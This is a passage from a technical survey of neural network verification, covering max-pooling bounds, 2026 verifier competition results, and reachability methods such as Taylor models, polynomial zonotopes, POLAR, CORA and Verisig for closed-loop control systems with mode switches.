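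y ≤ 2 − 2r + (1 + r)·a/3 + r·b

is valid and has height 2.5 at the centre of the input range. A plane's average height equals its height at the centre, so all these planes leave the same volume. Their highest values range from 3 at r = 0 to 4 at r = 1. The ReLU rewriting with a triangle gives r = 1/2, and MaxLin gives r = 0.

Xiao and colleagues attribute MaxLin's advantage to the layer before pooling. Minimizing the volume for one layer is a good goal when the neighbouring layers are linear, but pooling usually follows an activation. They prove that if the activation is ReLU, bounded above by its usual line, MaxLin's upper plane is the tightest for the two layers together.

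They measured the largest change to every pixel that provably leaves the classification the same, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ti-Lin and MaxLin both ran inside an existing verifier, CNN-Cert, and the comparison changed only the pooling bounds. These are some of the results:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin's gain over Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 5 layers, ReLU | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 49.3% |
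| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 3 layers, sigmoid | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 | 25.7% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), 8 layers, ReLU | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 21.4% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet), 7 layers, ReLU | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 4.1% |

MaxLin's largest gain, 110.6% over CNN-Cert, is in the first row. On the same network, MaxLin's gain over Ti-Lin was 35.7% when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change and 32.9% when it applied to the sum of the changes to all pixels. Ti-Lin's own evaluation covered 13 types of network with pooling and reported gains of up to 43.14% over another verifier, DeepPoly, and up to 235.54% over CNN-Cert, although the abstract gives the second figure as 253.54%.

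In a second framework, ERAN, Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with DeepPoly and 3DCertify, which searches through a set of candidate planes for each window. On a small digit classifier, MaxLin certified a change of 0.0045, compared with 0.0028 for DeepPoly and 0.0032 for 3DCertify. Its bounds were larger than DeepPoly's on all 11 networks and larger than 3DCertify's on ten. On the other, a sigmoid network, its bound was 1.4% smaller than 3DCertify's, but 3DCertify took about five times as long.

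Each of these averages comes from only ten images, and the percentages don't show how small some of the bounds are. One brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. MaxLin's best bound on the digits lets every pixel change by almost seven levels. Its bounds in the table for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are smaller than one level, so the only 8-bit image they cover is the original. The Tiny ImageNet bound also took about three hours per image to compute.

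### Pooling in the 2026 competition

Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers contain max-pooling, as Ladner and colleagues list them.

| Benchmark | Cases | Best result | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 18 | α,β-CROWN proved all 18 | Vibecheck proved 16, PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | α,β-CROWN falsified 36 | Vibecheck falsified 22, PyRAT 1 |
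| CCTSDB-YOLO | 39 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each proved 11 and falsified 28 | None listed |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v each falsified all 6 | NNV falsified 2 |

VGG16 is the clearest evidence that proofs about large networks with max-pooling are possible. It has 138 million parameters, and the requirements allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The cases with few pixels are much easier than might be expected from the network's size. Two 3 × 3 convolutions come before the first pooling layer, so changing one pixel affects at most a 5 × 5 patch of values in each channel. That patch overlaps at most nine of the channel's 12,544 pooling windows, and the rest have fixed values. For the cases with many pixels, the difficulty also depends on how far each pixel may change, which the benchmark's description does not specify.

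NNV and nnenum, which both use ImageStar, entered the VGG16 benchmark but do not appear in its results. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every case, so both tools probably did. Yet NNV solved every case of CCTSDB-YOLO, whose inputs vary in only two dimensions. This difference is consistent with how star sets work, since a set with two coefficients can split into far fewer parts than one with thousands.

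No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign cases, but pooling is probably not the main reason. At least 36 of the cases have counterexamples, which show that the network's classification does change. These networks also round values to −1 or 1, which makes their outputs jump. The nine cases that α,β-CROWN left open could be true or false.

MaxLin did not take part in the competition. Xiao and colleagues reported in 2024 that it certified more images than α,β-CROWN in less time on a set of ERAN benchmarks, but they used an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN developers now list max-pooling as directly supported, so it does not need to be rewritten using ReLUs.

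### Replacing max-pooling with a linear layer

A designer who expects to verify a network can avoid the problem by using average pooling, which returns the mean of each window, or a strided convolution, which shrinks the image by computing weighted sums only at some positions, such as every second one. Both operations are linear, so zonotopes and star sets represent their outputs exactly, without new factors or splits, and linear bound propagation needs no relaxation.

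If a is in [0, 3] and b is in [1, 2], their average is between 0.5 and 2.5. If both depend on the same starting state, an average-pooling layer preserves that dependence unchanged. When the layer averages four inputs, a change in one input changes the output by a quarter as much, whereas max-pooling can pass on the full change.

Replacing max-pooling with average pooling dilutes a strong signal. If one value in a 2 × 2 window is 1 and the others are 0, max-pooling returns 1 and average pooling returns 0.25. This could matter for a thin lane marking or a distant runway light. A strided convolution can learn more suitable weights, but it still applies the same weights wherever the signal falls in the window. Either replacement changes the function the network computes, so the designer has to retrain the network and measure its accuracy on the task, and a proof about the new network does not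 apply to the old one.

One of the competition's aviation benchmarks has this simpler structure. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings, using only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. Seven tools solved all 62 cases. But these networks have at most 262,000 parameters, so it is unclear how much leaving out pooling made them easier to verify.

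### Pooling inside a control loop

The four pooling benchmarks test networks without a plant, the controllers in the closed-loop competition have no images to pool, and the lane-keeping and landing studies leave the camera network out of the closed-loop calculation. So none of these results includes a max-pooling layer in a closed-loop proof.

Such a proof would need more than the range of each pooling output. In the example, the range [1, 3] is exact, but it does not show how y depends on a and b, and therefore on the position of the vehicle. The planes y ≥ a and y ≤ a/3 + 2 keep part of that dependence, with a gap that grows from 0 at a = 3 to 2 at a = 0. In a loop, this gap adds uncertainty to the vehicle's next position, which widens the range of images at the next step and can leave more windows in which no input is certain to be the largest.

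## Carrying the network's bounds through the physical dynamics

Where the plant can go depends on which command the network issues in each state, not just on the range of commands it can issue. An analysis that doesn't track which command goes with which state can fail even when its bounds on the network's output are exact.

### Losing the link between state and command

Take a vehicle whose offset x changes at each step by a command u = −0.5·ReLU(x), so that

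x⁺ = x + u.

The vehicle starts with x between 1 and 1.2. For positive offsets the ReLU returns x itself, so the offset halves at every step. Suppose a tool stores one interval for x and another for u, and adds the two:

| Step | True range of x | Computed range of x | Computed range of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 1.2] | [1, 1.2] | [−0.6, −0.5] |
| 1 | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.7] | [−0.35, −0.2] |
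| 2 | [0.25, 0.3] | [0.05, 0.5] | [−0.25, −0.025] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.15] | [−0.2, 0.475] | [−0.2375, 0] |

At every step, the range of u is exactly what the network can output over the computed range of x. The error comes from adding the two ranges, which pairs x = 1 with u = −0.6, a value the network outputs only at x = 1.2. The true range halves at each step, while the computed one grows by half. After ten steps the true offset is about 0.001, but the computed range is [−1.86, 0.475]. If x were required to stay at or above −1, the tool would have to return "unknown" at the seventh step.

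A bound that keeps u as a function of x removes the error. The starting offset can be written as x = 1.1 + 0.1α, where α is any number between −1 and 1. The command is then u = −0.55 − 0.05α, with the same α, so x + u = 0.55 + 0.05α. After three steps the offset is 0.1375 + 0.0125α, which gives exactly the true range.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weak closed-loop results of some earlier tools to this loss. Its example is NNV, which bounds the network with star sets and passes the result to CORA for the plant analysis. Such a tool is designed to bound the network's output range, so it does not track how the command depends on the state.

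The same problem affects perception contracts. The loosest contract in the earlier worked example allowed any estimate y from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2, and the next offset was x − 0.5y. For x between −1 and 1, the estimates range from −4 to 4. Treating x and y as separate intervals puts the next offset between −3 and 3, which breaks the requirement |x| ≤ 1. Writing the estimate as y = 2x + 2ε, with ε between −1 and 1, gives a next offset of −ε, which meets the requirement. Each step needs a new ε because the network can make a different error each time.

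### One control period

A tool that preserves the link follows the standard procedure for a control step, but replaces the separate sets of states and commands with functions of the starting state:

1. Enclose the state. Write each state variable at the start of the period as a function of the starting state, plus an error term.
2. Bound the network. Pass these functions through the layers, so that the command also becomes a function of the starting state plus an error term.
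3. Integrate the plant. Add the command to the state as an extra variable with du/dt = 0, and enclose all trajectories over the period.
4. Reduce the representation. Merge or drop terms when there are too many, and enlarge the error term to compensate.
5. Check the property over the whole period, then go on to the next one.

The cruise-control requirement is that the gap minus 1.4 times the following car's speed exceeds 10. In the last step, a tool should bound this expression as a whole, because the gap and the speed still depend on the same starting state.

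### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial in the starting state and I is an interval called the remainder. The starting state is usually rescaled so that each variable runs from −1 to 1. The pair encloses a function f if f(α) lies in p(α) + I for every α in the domain. Despite the name, p need not come from a Taylor series.

To add two Taylor models, one adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. Multiplication, which a plant model needs for terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading, is less precise. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the remainder of a product as

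B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂,

where B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p. Take 1 + α and 1 − α, each with remainder [−0.1, 0.1]. Their product is 1 − α² with remainder [−0.41, 0.41], four times as wide. If the tool keeps only terms of degree 1, the −α² must also go into the remainder, which becomes [−1.41, 0.41].

A higher degree reduces this loss but requires more terms. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 70 terms in four variables and up to 1,820 in 12, the number a typical drone model uses. The tool needs such a polynomial for every state variable.

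### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope has two kinds of factors, all between −1 and 1. The dependent factors α can appear in several terms, with powers and products, and they carry the link to the starting state. Each independent factor β appears in one term only and represents an error. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example in the plane:

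(4 + 2α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁³α₂ + β₁, 4 + 2α₂ + 2α₁³α₂).

The set can be curved and non-convex, which an ordinary zonotope cannot be. Finding its exact limits takes a lot of computation, so CORA bounds each term separately. For the first coordinate, this gives a range of −2 to 10, although the true minimum is 0.

A Taylor model's remainder is a box with sides parallel to the axes, whereas the β terms form a zonotope, whose vectors can point in any direction. This matters when the dynamics rotate the state. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees. After one step, a square error box is tilted, and the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it is √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the true error set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it because its vectors rotate with the state.

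When CORA combines the state with the command, it keeps the same α factors in both. Kochdumper and colleagues had to define a special operation for this, because the usual operation for combining two sets gives each its own factors. In the vehicle example, the usual operation would replace the α in u with a new factor and bring back the range [0.4, 0.7] at the first step.

### Integrating the plant

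Taylor-model tools commonly rewrite the differential equation as an integral and then check a guess. Take dx/dt = −x from x₀ in [1, 1.2], over a step of 0.1 seconds. The solution satisfies

x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

Repeated substitution gives the candidate polynomial p = x₀(1 − t + t²/2). The tool tries the error interval J = [−0.00023, 0.00023] and substitutes p + J for x on the right-hand side. The result differs from p by a term of at most 1.2 · 0.1³/6 = 0.0002, plus at most 0.1 · 0.00023 from the integral of J. The total is at most 0.000223, which fits inside J, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies in p + J throughout the step. If the result did not fit, the tool would try a wider J or a shorter step.

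CORA instead replaces the plant's equations by polynomials around the current set and bounds the resulting error. Kochdumper and colleagues chose this method because it works well with polynomial zonotopes, but their closed-loop algorithm can use any reachability method for nonlinear systems.

### Verisig and Verisig 2.0

Ivanov's tool Verisig turns the network itself into differential equations. The derivative of the sigmoid function σ is σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, define g(t) = σ(tz). Then

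dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2,

and at time 1 the solution g(1) is the neuron's output σ(z). The "time" here is only a device for the calculation, and the plant's variables stay fixed while it runs.

Each layer becomes a mode of a hybrid system. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system switches to the next layer's mode, computes the new weighted sums, and sets every g back to 1/2. A controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a linear output becomes a system with four modes and 32 variables, not counting the clock and the output. An existing tool for hybrid systems can then analyse the network together with the plant. Ivanov used Flow*, which computes flowpipes from Taylor models.

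For tanh, the equation is dg/dt = z(1 − g²), starting from 0. ReLU does not fit the method because ReLU(tz) grows at the constant rate ReLU(z), so the equation would have to contain the value it is meant to compute. The method also needs two variables for every neuron in the widest layer, which makes the reachability problem high-dimensional even for a simple plant.

In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues drop the differential equations and pass Taylor models through the layers directly, using a Taylor expansion of each activation around the middle of its input range. This requires derivatives, so the method too handles sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU. It controls the remainder by preconditioning, which changes coordinates so that the error box fits the set better, and by shrink wrapping, which moves the remainder into the polynomial. For example, shrink wrapping turns 0.55 + 0.05α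 with remainder [−0.01, 0.01] into 0.55 + 0.06α with no remainder. The range is the same, but later steps can now track all of it. However, a given α no longer corresponds exactly to one starting state.

Le and colleagues apply shrink wrapping to controllers that compute each command by gradient descent rather than with a trained network. Their drone controller runs ten times per second and makes five descent updates each time, so five seconds of control involve 250 updates, and the error in each can carry into the next. They shrink-wrap the physical state and the controller's internal state separately, which splits one large problem into two smaller ones.

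### ReachNN and POLAR

ReachNN approximates the whole network by a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only the network's values at a grid of points. To bound the error, it compares the polynomial with the network at sample points and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them. The network only has to be continuous, so it can contain ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or a mixture of them, and in principle max-pooling too. The number of inputs limits the method, because a polynomial of degree 3 in each input needs 16 grid points for two inputs, 4,096 for six and about 17 million for twelve. Sherlock, a tool for ReLU networks, also fits a polynomial to the whole network and has a similar limitation.

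POLAR applies Bernstein polynomials to one neuron at a time. Each activation has a single input, so the grid stays small however many inputs the network has. POLAR accepts any continuous activation of one variable, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Max-pooling takes several inputs, so it must first be rewritten with ReLUs.

The error of a Bernstein approximation to a ReLU has a simple, exact bound. The ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial never falls below it, and the gap is largest at the kink, z = 0. On [−1, 1] the polynomial of degree 2 is (z + 1)²/4, which is 0.25 at z = 0, so ReLU(z) lies between this polynomial minus 0.25 and the polynomial itself.

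For smooth activations, POLAR also computes a Taylor expansion and keeps whichever approximation leaves the smaller remainder after the layer. It has to compare them at that point because the polynomial with the smaller error on its own can produce the larger remainder once the tool inserts an uncertain input, as Huang and colleagues show with a sigmoid.

POLAR also postpones the wrapping effect, using what Huang and colleagues call a symbolic remainder. It stores the remainder's original box with the matrix that later layers apply to it, and converts the result to an interval only at the end, rather than putting a new box around the remainder at every layer. The bookkeeping grows with the square of the number of layers, which is manageable for controllers with a handful of layers. Wang and colleagues present POLAR's successor, POLAR-Express.

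### CORA

CORA replaces each activation with a quadratic polynomial, applies that polynomial to a polynomial zonotope and adds the proven error as new β terms. It accepts ReLU, sigmoid and tanh because the method needs only a polynomial and a bound on its error. For ReLU, the difference from the quadratic is also quadratic on each side of zero, so a formula gives its exact bounds. For sigmoid and tanh, CORA samples the difference and uses a bound on the slopes to limit how much it can change between samples.

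One of its ReLU formulas touches the lower end of the input range [l, u] with slope zero and meets the ReLU at the upper end:

u·(z − l)²/(u − l)².

On [−1, 1] this is (z + 1)²/4, the same polynomial as POLAR's. If the vehicle starts anywhere in [−1, 1], its ReLU is unstable and the true range after one step is [−1, 0.5]. Separate intervals give [−1.5, 1], a zonotope with two parallel lines gives [−1, 0.75], and the quadratic gives [−1, 0.625]. The zonotope removes much of the intervals' error because it keeps the link between the vehicle's state and the ReLU's output. The quadratic removes some of the rest because it also follows the bend in the ReLU.

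Quadratic approximations quickly increase the number of terms. Squaring a sum of ten dependent terms and adding the original terms gives 65, and doing the same at the next layer gives 2,210, before CORA merges duplicates. CORA therefore has to reduce the set repeatedly by moving small terms into the error part, which weakens the link to the starting state. Linear approximations also help control the size because they add no dependent terms. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the others.

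### JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Both work well on their own, but converting between them at every control period can lose dependency information. For example, no zonotope exactly represents the Taylor model α + 0.2α². The smallest enclosure that keeps the α term is 0.1 + α ± 0.1, which replaces 0.2α² with a range that doesn't depend on α.

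Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, observe that the accumulated error can quickly make the result useless. They reduce this error by using zonotopes made of one vector for each state variable plus an axis-aligned box. Such a zonotope translates exactly into a Taylor model, with the vectors as its linear terms and the box as its remainder. Converting a Taylor model into a zonotope for the network still requires enclosing the nonlinear terms in the box. JuliaReach accepts ReLU, sigmoid and tanh because zonotopes can enclose each of these functions between parallel lines.

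CROWN-Reach also combines two methods, but its network bounds are already functions of the state. It computes linear lower and upper bounds on the command with CROWN or α-CROWN, then inserts them into the Taylor models that Flow* uses for the plant. It accepts ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, as well as more unusual architectures, because the underlying library can build linear bounds for each operation in a network. To compensate for loose linear bounds, CROWN-Reach splits the set of states and analyses the pieces in parallel. Its developers had not published a full description of the algorithm when Sasaki and colleagues wrote their report on the 2026 competition.

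### immrax and OVERT

immrax tracks a lower and an upper limit for each state variable and treats these limits as the state of a new system with twice as many variables. A single trajectory of the new system then bounds every trajectory of the original. To find how fast the lower limit of a variable moves, it is enough to consider states where that variable is at its lower limit, since no trajectory can cross the limit anywhere else.

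In one dimension this can be exact. If the vehicle's command acts continuously, so that dx/dt = −0.5·ReLU(x), the bounds on x from a start in [1, 1.2] are e^(−t/2) and 1.2·e^(−t/2). With several variables, the method bounds each one while letting the others range over the whole box, so it loses the relationships between them. immrax therefore has a second method, which uses polytopes and a linear approximation of the dynamics around a central trajectory.

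Both methods obtain their network bounds from CROWN, so CROWN determines which activations they can accept. immrax's continuous feedback changed the result on the inverted pendulum. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar disparity on an attitude-control problem.

OVERT relaxes the plant instead of the network, using what Xie and Alanwar describe as sound piecewise-linear over-approximation. Suppose the equations of motion contain x² for x between 0 and 1. The chord y = x bounds the curve from above, and the tangents at 0, 0.5 and 1 bound it from below. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most 0.25. Replacing the chord with two chords that meet at x = 0.5 reduces the maximum gap to 0.125, but requires a binary variable to select the chord.

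After this replacement, the plant is described by the same kind of constraints as a ReLU network, so a mixed-integer solver can handle both together. Solving them as one set of constraints preserves the link between state and command. OVERT can handle ReLU layers because they are piecewise linear, but a sigmoid layer would first need a piecewise-linear relaxation. The approach applies to discrete-time plants, so a continuous-time plant also needs a bound on the error from discretizing time.

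### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set reduces every error that grows with the size of the set. Even the separate intervals in the vehicle example improve. If the tool cuts [1, 1.2] into ten equal pieces, the combined range after three steps is [0.0925, 0.1825]. This is still more than three times as wide as the true range, compared with 27 times as wide without splitting.

The gain can be larger with nonlinear dynamics. Huang and colleagues ran POLAR for 50 steps on a drone model with 12 state variables, using polynomials of degree 4. Reducing the radius of the starting set from 0.4 to 0.2 cut the final remainder on one variable from 0.037 to 0.00081, a factor of about 46.

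The number of pieces to analyse grows exponentially with the number of variables that the tool splits. Halving each of six uncertain variables gives 64 pieces, and halving each of twelve gives 4,096. Splitting each variable into ten gives a million pieces for six variables and a trillion for twelve. The tool can analyse the pieces in parallel because they are independent, but their number soon exceeds what the hardware can handle.

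It therefore matters which variables to split and where. Ivanov verified a controller for Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. Only the starting position was uncertain, between −0.6 and −0.4, and he cut this range into 13 unequal intervals. A uniform grid would have been wasteful, because the network's commands change quickly in some parts of the range and slowly in others. Verisig proved the requirement, a total reward of at least 90, on 12 of the intervals. The remaining interval contained a real counterexample, in which the car started at −0.6 and earned a reward of 88. For a drone with six state variables, Ivanov split only two position variables into four parts each, so 16 pieces were enough.

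*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes a method that gives each source of uncertainty its own symbol and limits how many symbols the sets may contain. The symbols' coefficients show how much each starting variable contributes to the current width, and the method uses them to decide how to partition the starting set. If the final offset is 0.3α₁ + 0.02α₂, halving the range of α₁ removes far more width than halving the range of α₂. Splitting the starting set cannot remove uncertainty that enters later, such as a new perception error at every step.

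### Finding the cause of a widening flowpipe

A flowpipe can widen because the system's trajectories themselves spread out. In Ivanov's Mountain Car analysis, the sets stayed narrow until the car began to drive quickly downhill. Comparing the flowpipe with a few hundred simulations from the starting set can help identify the cause. A tighter method will hardly help if the simulations fill most of the flowpipe. If they fill only a small part, the analysis is more likely to have caused the widening, although random runs can miss extreme trajectories.

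The first period in which the flowpipe becomes much wider than the simulations is the most informative. Later periods are misleading because the errors increase each other. To find the cause, one can record the widths of the polynomial part and the error part separately after each operation in that first period.

| Observation | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The command's range is much wider than the network's outputs on samples from the same set of states | Network bound | Raise the degree of the activation polynomials or optimise the slopes |
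| The ranges of state and command both fit the samples, but the next set of states is too wide | Lost link between state and command | Keep the same factors in both, or avoid converting between representations |
| The error part grows while the command is constant | Plant integration | Shorten the internal time step or raise the polynomial degree |
| The width jumps when the tool merges or drops terms | Reduction | Allow more terms |

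Each test should change only one setting, as in Xie and Alanwar's comparison of Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. They found that raising the polynomial degree eventually stopped helping, and they traced this limit to the box that stored the errors rather than to the system's dynamics.

In the drone experiments by Huang and colleagues, with a starting set of radius 0.05 and polynomials of degree 2, plain Taylor models left a remainder of 0.00075 after 50 steps. Allowing Bernstein polynomials as well reduced it to 0.00068, while symbolic remainders alone reduced it to 0.00013. Most of this error therefore came from wrapping the remainder between layers rather than from approximating the sigmoids, whose input ranges were narrow. At a radius of 0.4, POLAR could complete the 50 steps only with both techniques and polynomials of degree 4.

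On the same drone, Verisig 2.0 failed because the remainder of the network's output had reached 10¹⁵ by the fourth step. A shorter time step for the plant would not have helped at that point, since the bounds on the command were already too wide to be useful when the integration began.

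## Handling mode switches and discrete decisions

If some states in a set meet a hybrid system's guard and others do not, the analysis has to follow both modes.

### When a set straddles a guard

Suppose a vehicle drifts outwards by 0.1 at each step, and its software pulls it back by 0.5 once the offset x has reached 1:

x⁺ = x + 0.1 if x < 1, and x⁺ = x − 0.5 if x ≥ 1.

Starting offsets from 0.95 to 1.05 lie on both sides of this guard. The part below 1 drifts to [1.05, 1.1), and the rest moves to [0.5, 0.55]. The analysis now has two branches, and either may straddle the guard again. If every branch splits into b branches at every step, there are b^T branches after T steps. With b = 2, five seconds of control at ten steps per second give 2⁵⁰ branches, about 10¹⁵.

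Merging the two branches stops this growth but loosens the bounds. The smallest interval that contains both is [0.5, 1.1], six times as wide as the starting set. This interval also straddles the guard, and stepping and merging again gives the same interval, so it never narrows.

Waiting one step before merging avoids the loss. The first branch moves to [0.55, 0.6) and the second to [0.6, 0.65]. Each has drifted once and turned back once, so the offset in both is x₀ − 0.4, where x₀ is the starting offset. Merging them into [0.55, 0.65] adds no unreachable states and preserves the offset's dependence on x₀.

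### How perception error widens the guard

Real software tests an estimate of the offset because it has no access to the true value. If the estimate is accurate to within 0.1, a vehicle may already turn back at a true offset of 0.9, or may still be drifting just short of 1.1. The analysis must therefore replace the forced switch at 1 with an optional switch at any true offset between 0.9 and 1.1.

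The whole starting set lies inside this band, so both branches now apply to all of it and produce [1.05, 1.15] and [0.45, 0.55]. The first interval can split again at the next step, because offsets below 1.1 may drift again and come close to 1.2. With perfect perception, the offset always stayed below 1.1.

Perception error also makes splitting the starting set less effective. With perfect perception, a cut at x = 1 leaves two pieces with one mode each. With perception error, even a single state inside the band has two possible successors. A set of width w moving past the guard straddles it while its centre travels a distance w, and a perception error of e extends this distance to w + 2e. For w = 0.1 and e = 0.1, the distance is 0.3, and splitting cannot reduce it below 2e = 0.2.

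### Intersecting, jumping and merging

If the software tests the guard only when it samples the state, a tool can divide the set at that instant. A guard on the continuous motion is harder to handle, because different states reach it at different times. A tool then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Find the segments of the flowpipe that intersect the guard.
2. Enclose the part of each segment that lies in the guard.
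3. Apply the jump. The results are starting sets for the new mode.
4. Continue the old mode as well. If the guard forces the switch, only states that have not yet reached it continue. If the guard merely permits the switch, all states that the old mode still allows continue.
5. Merge the starting sets or follow each one separately.

The second step is difficult with some set representations. A zonotope is centrally symmetric, and cutting off one side usually breaks the symmetry, so the tool has to enclose the remainder in a new zonotope. Constrained zonotopes, whose factors must also satisfy linear equations, can represent the intersection with a flat guard exactly. A tool that uses Taylor models can instead shrink the box of starting states to those that may reach the guard.

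The fifth step determines the number of flowpipes. A set 0.1 wide that moves at speed 1 takes 0.1 seconds to cross a guard, so with time steps of 0.005 seconds at least 20 segments intersect it. If each segment started its own flowpipe and each of those flowpipes crossed a second guard in the same way, there would be at least 400 flowpipes.

Branches can merge only if they are in the same mode, since different modes follow different equations. Even then, they usually depend on the starting state in different ways, so a set that covers both needs a larger error term. It seems sensible to merge branches that largely overlap, and to keep them separate if the merged set would touch a guard or a bad state that neither branch touches alone.

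### Guards in the nonlinear competition

The annual competition has a separate category for nonlinear systems without neural networks. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) present its results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*. Six tools took part, and two of the seven problems involve guards on the state or an optional switch.

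In the first, a spacecraft approaches a space station and changes controller when it is 100 metres away. It may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes, after which it drifts without control and must not hit the station. CORA used time steps of 0.05 minutes for the final approach. At that step size, the 30-minute window contains 600 steps, and the abort could begin in any of them.

Ariadne did not finish, because the optional switch produced too many trajectories and Ariadne has no strategy for recombining them. It had failed for the same reason in the 2025 edition. CORA solved the problem in 37 seconds. It intersected the sets with the guards using constrained zonotopes, then enclosed each result in a zonotope bundle, an intersection of several zonotopes. JuliaReach took 61 seconds. It grouped the sets and enclosed position and velocity separately, which loses the dependency between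 them but was precise enough here. DynIbex has no built-in support for hybrid systems, but its developers added event detection and solved the problem in 141 seconds.

The other problem is a model of predators and prey whose orbit passes very close to the top of a circular guard. Depending on the exact starting state, a trajectory enters and leaves the circle once or twice, and a tool has to find both cases. Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach all did so, taking between 1.6 and 81 seconds. Their precision varied widely. JuliaReach enclosed the final states in a box of area 0.00009, while CORA's box had an area of 0.0089, just under the limit of 0.01. The problem is easier because the equations of motion are the same inside and outside the circle. If they differed, a wrongly detected crossing would also send the flowpipe in the wrong direction.

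A switch at a known time causes no branching. In the category's power-grid problem, a fault begins at 0.1 seconds and ends at 0.13, so Geretti and colleagues recommend three ordinary analyses in sequence. Only CORA solved the problem. The other tools had difficulty with its size and algebraic equations.

Guards can even make a flowpipe narrower. For a pair of coupled oscillators with no modes, CORA's developers added two artificial guards at right angles to the motion. States spread out along the direction of motion cross such a guard at different times but at nearly the same place, so the intersection is smaller than the set that arrives. Without these guards, the computed set would have grown enormously.

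### Branching measured with modelled sensors

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) measured how much branching occurs when a sensor model is part of the loop. They used Verisig on two systems. One is a version of Mountain Car whose controller receives the car's true velocity but must estimate its position from an image with varying contrast and blur. The other is the F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams.

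Shiny surfaces can deflect a LiDAR beam, and the sensor then reports its maximum range, as if there were a gap in the wall. A continuous network could approximate this jump only by also producing all the distances in between. Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which of 21 beams are deflected, and they set those readings to the maximum range. If the classifier could give either answer for a beam within the current set of states, the analysis has to branch. k such beams can produce up to 2^k different scans, or about two million if all 21 are uncertain.

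| System | Pieces of the starting set | Average branches | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, contrast | 816 | 1.26 | 13.4 hours |
| Mountain Car, blur | 2,057 | 1.02 | 17.4 hours |
| Mountain Car, both | 1,272 | 1.38 | 17.1 hours |
| F1/10 car | 8,236 | 6.88 | 3.0 hours |

The averages cover all the branches in an analysis, so they are not values of b for a single step. Mountain Car hardly branches because contrast and blur change the image smoothly. Its few branches may come from the limits on position and velocity, which make the model hybrid when the car reaches them.

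The F1/10 car's average of about seven suggests that the classifier's output was rarely ambiguous. Keeping the average that low required splitting the starting set into 8,236 pieces, even though only one coordinate of the starting position was uncertain, over a range of 0.2. Analysing the pieces one after another would take about 2.8 years. The analyses prove that the car, with an extra network filtering its scans, gets round a right-hand turn safely under the modelled noise.

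Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of branches in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They divide the state space into regions and use conformal prediction to bound the perception error separately in each. Each region then acts as an additional mode. Smaller regions allow tighter bounds but create more boundaries for a set to straddle, and the sets are already wider because they include the perception error.

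Geng and colleagues' algorithm merges similar branches during the analysis when their reachable sets overlap. The merged set contains both branches, so the result keeps its confidence level, but the set may be looser. They say this makes it possible to verify systems that previously branched too much. They tested the method on Mountain Car with images and on the racing car, this time steered by a conventional controller instead of a neural one. In both cases the reachable sets were much smaller than with an earlier method whose error bounds vary over time. The improvement must come from the regional bounds, since merging can only widen a set.

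### Networks that choose an advisory

A network's output can itself be a discrete decision. VerticalCAS, one of the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, is a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. Its inputs are the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's aircraft (h), the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft (v), and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation (τ). It has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Each network returns nine scores, and an argmax operation selects the advisory with the highest score as the new one.

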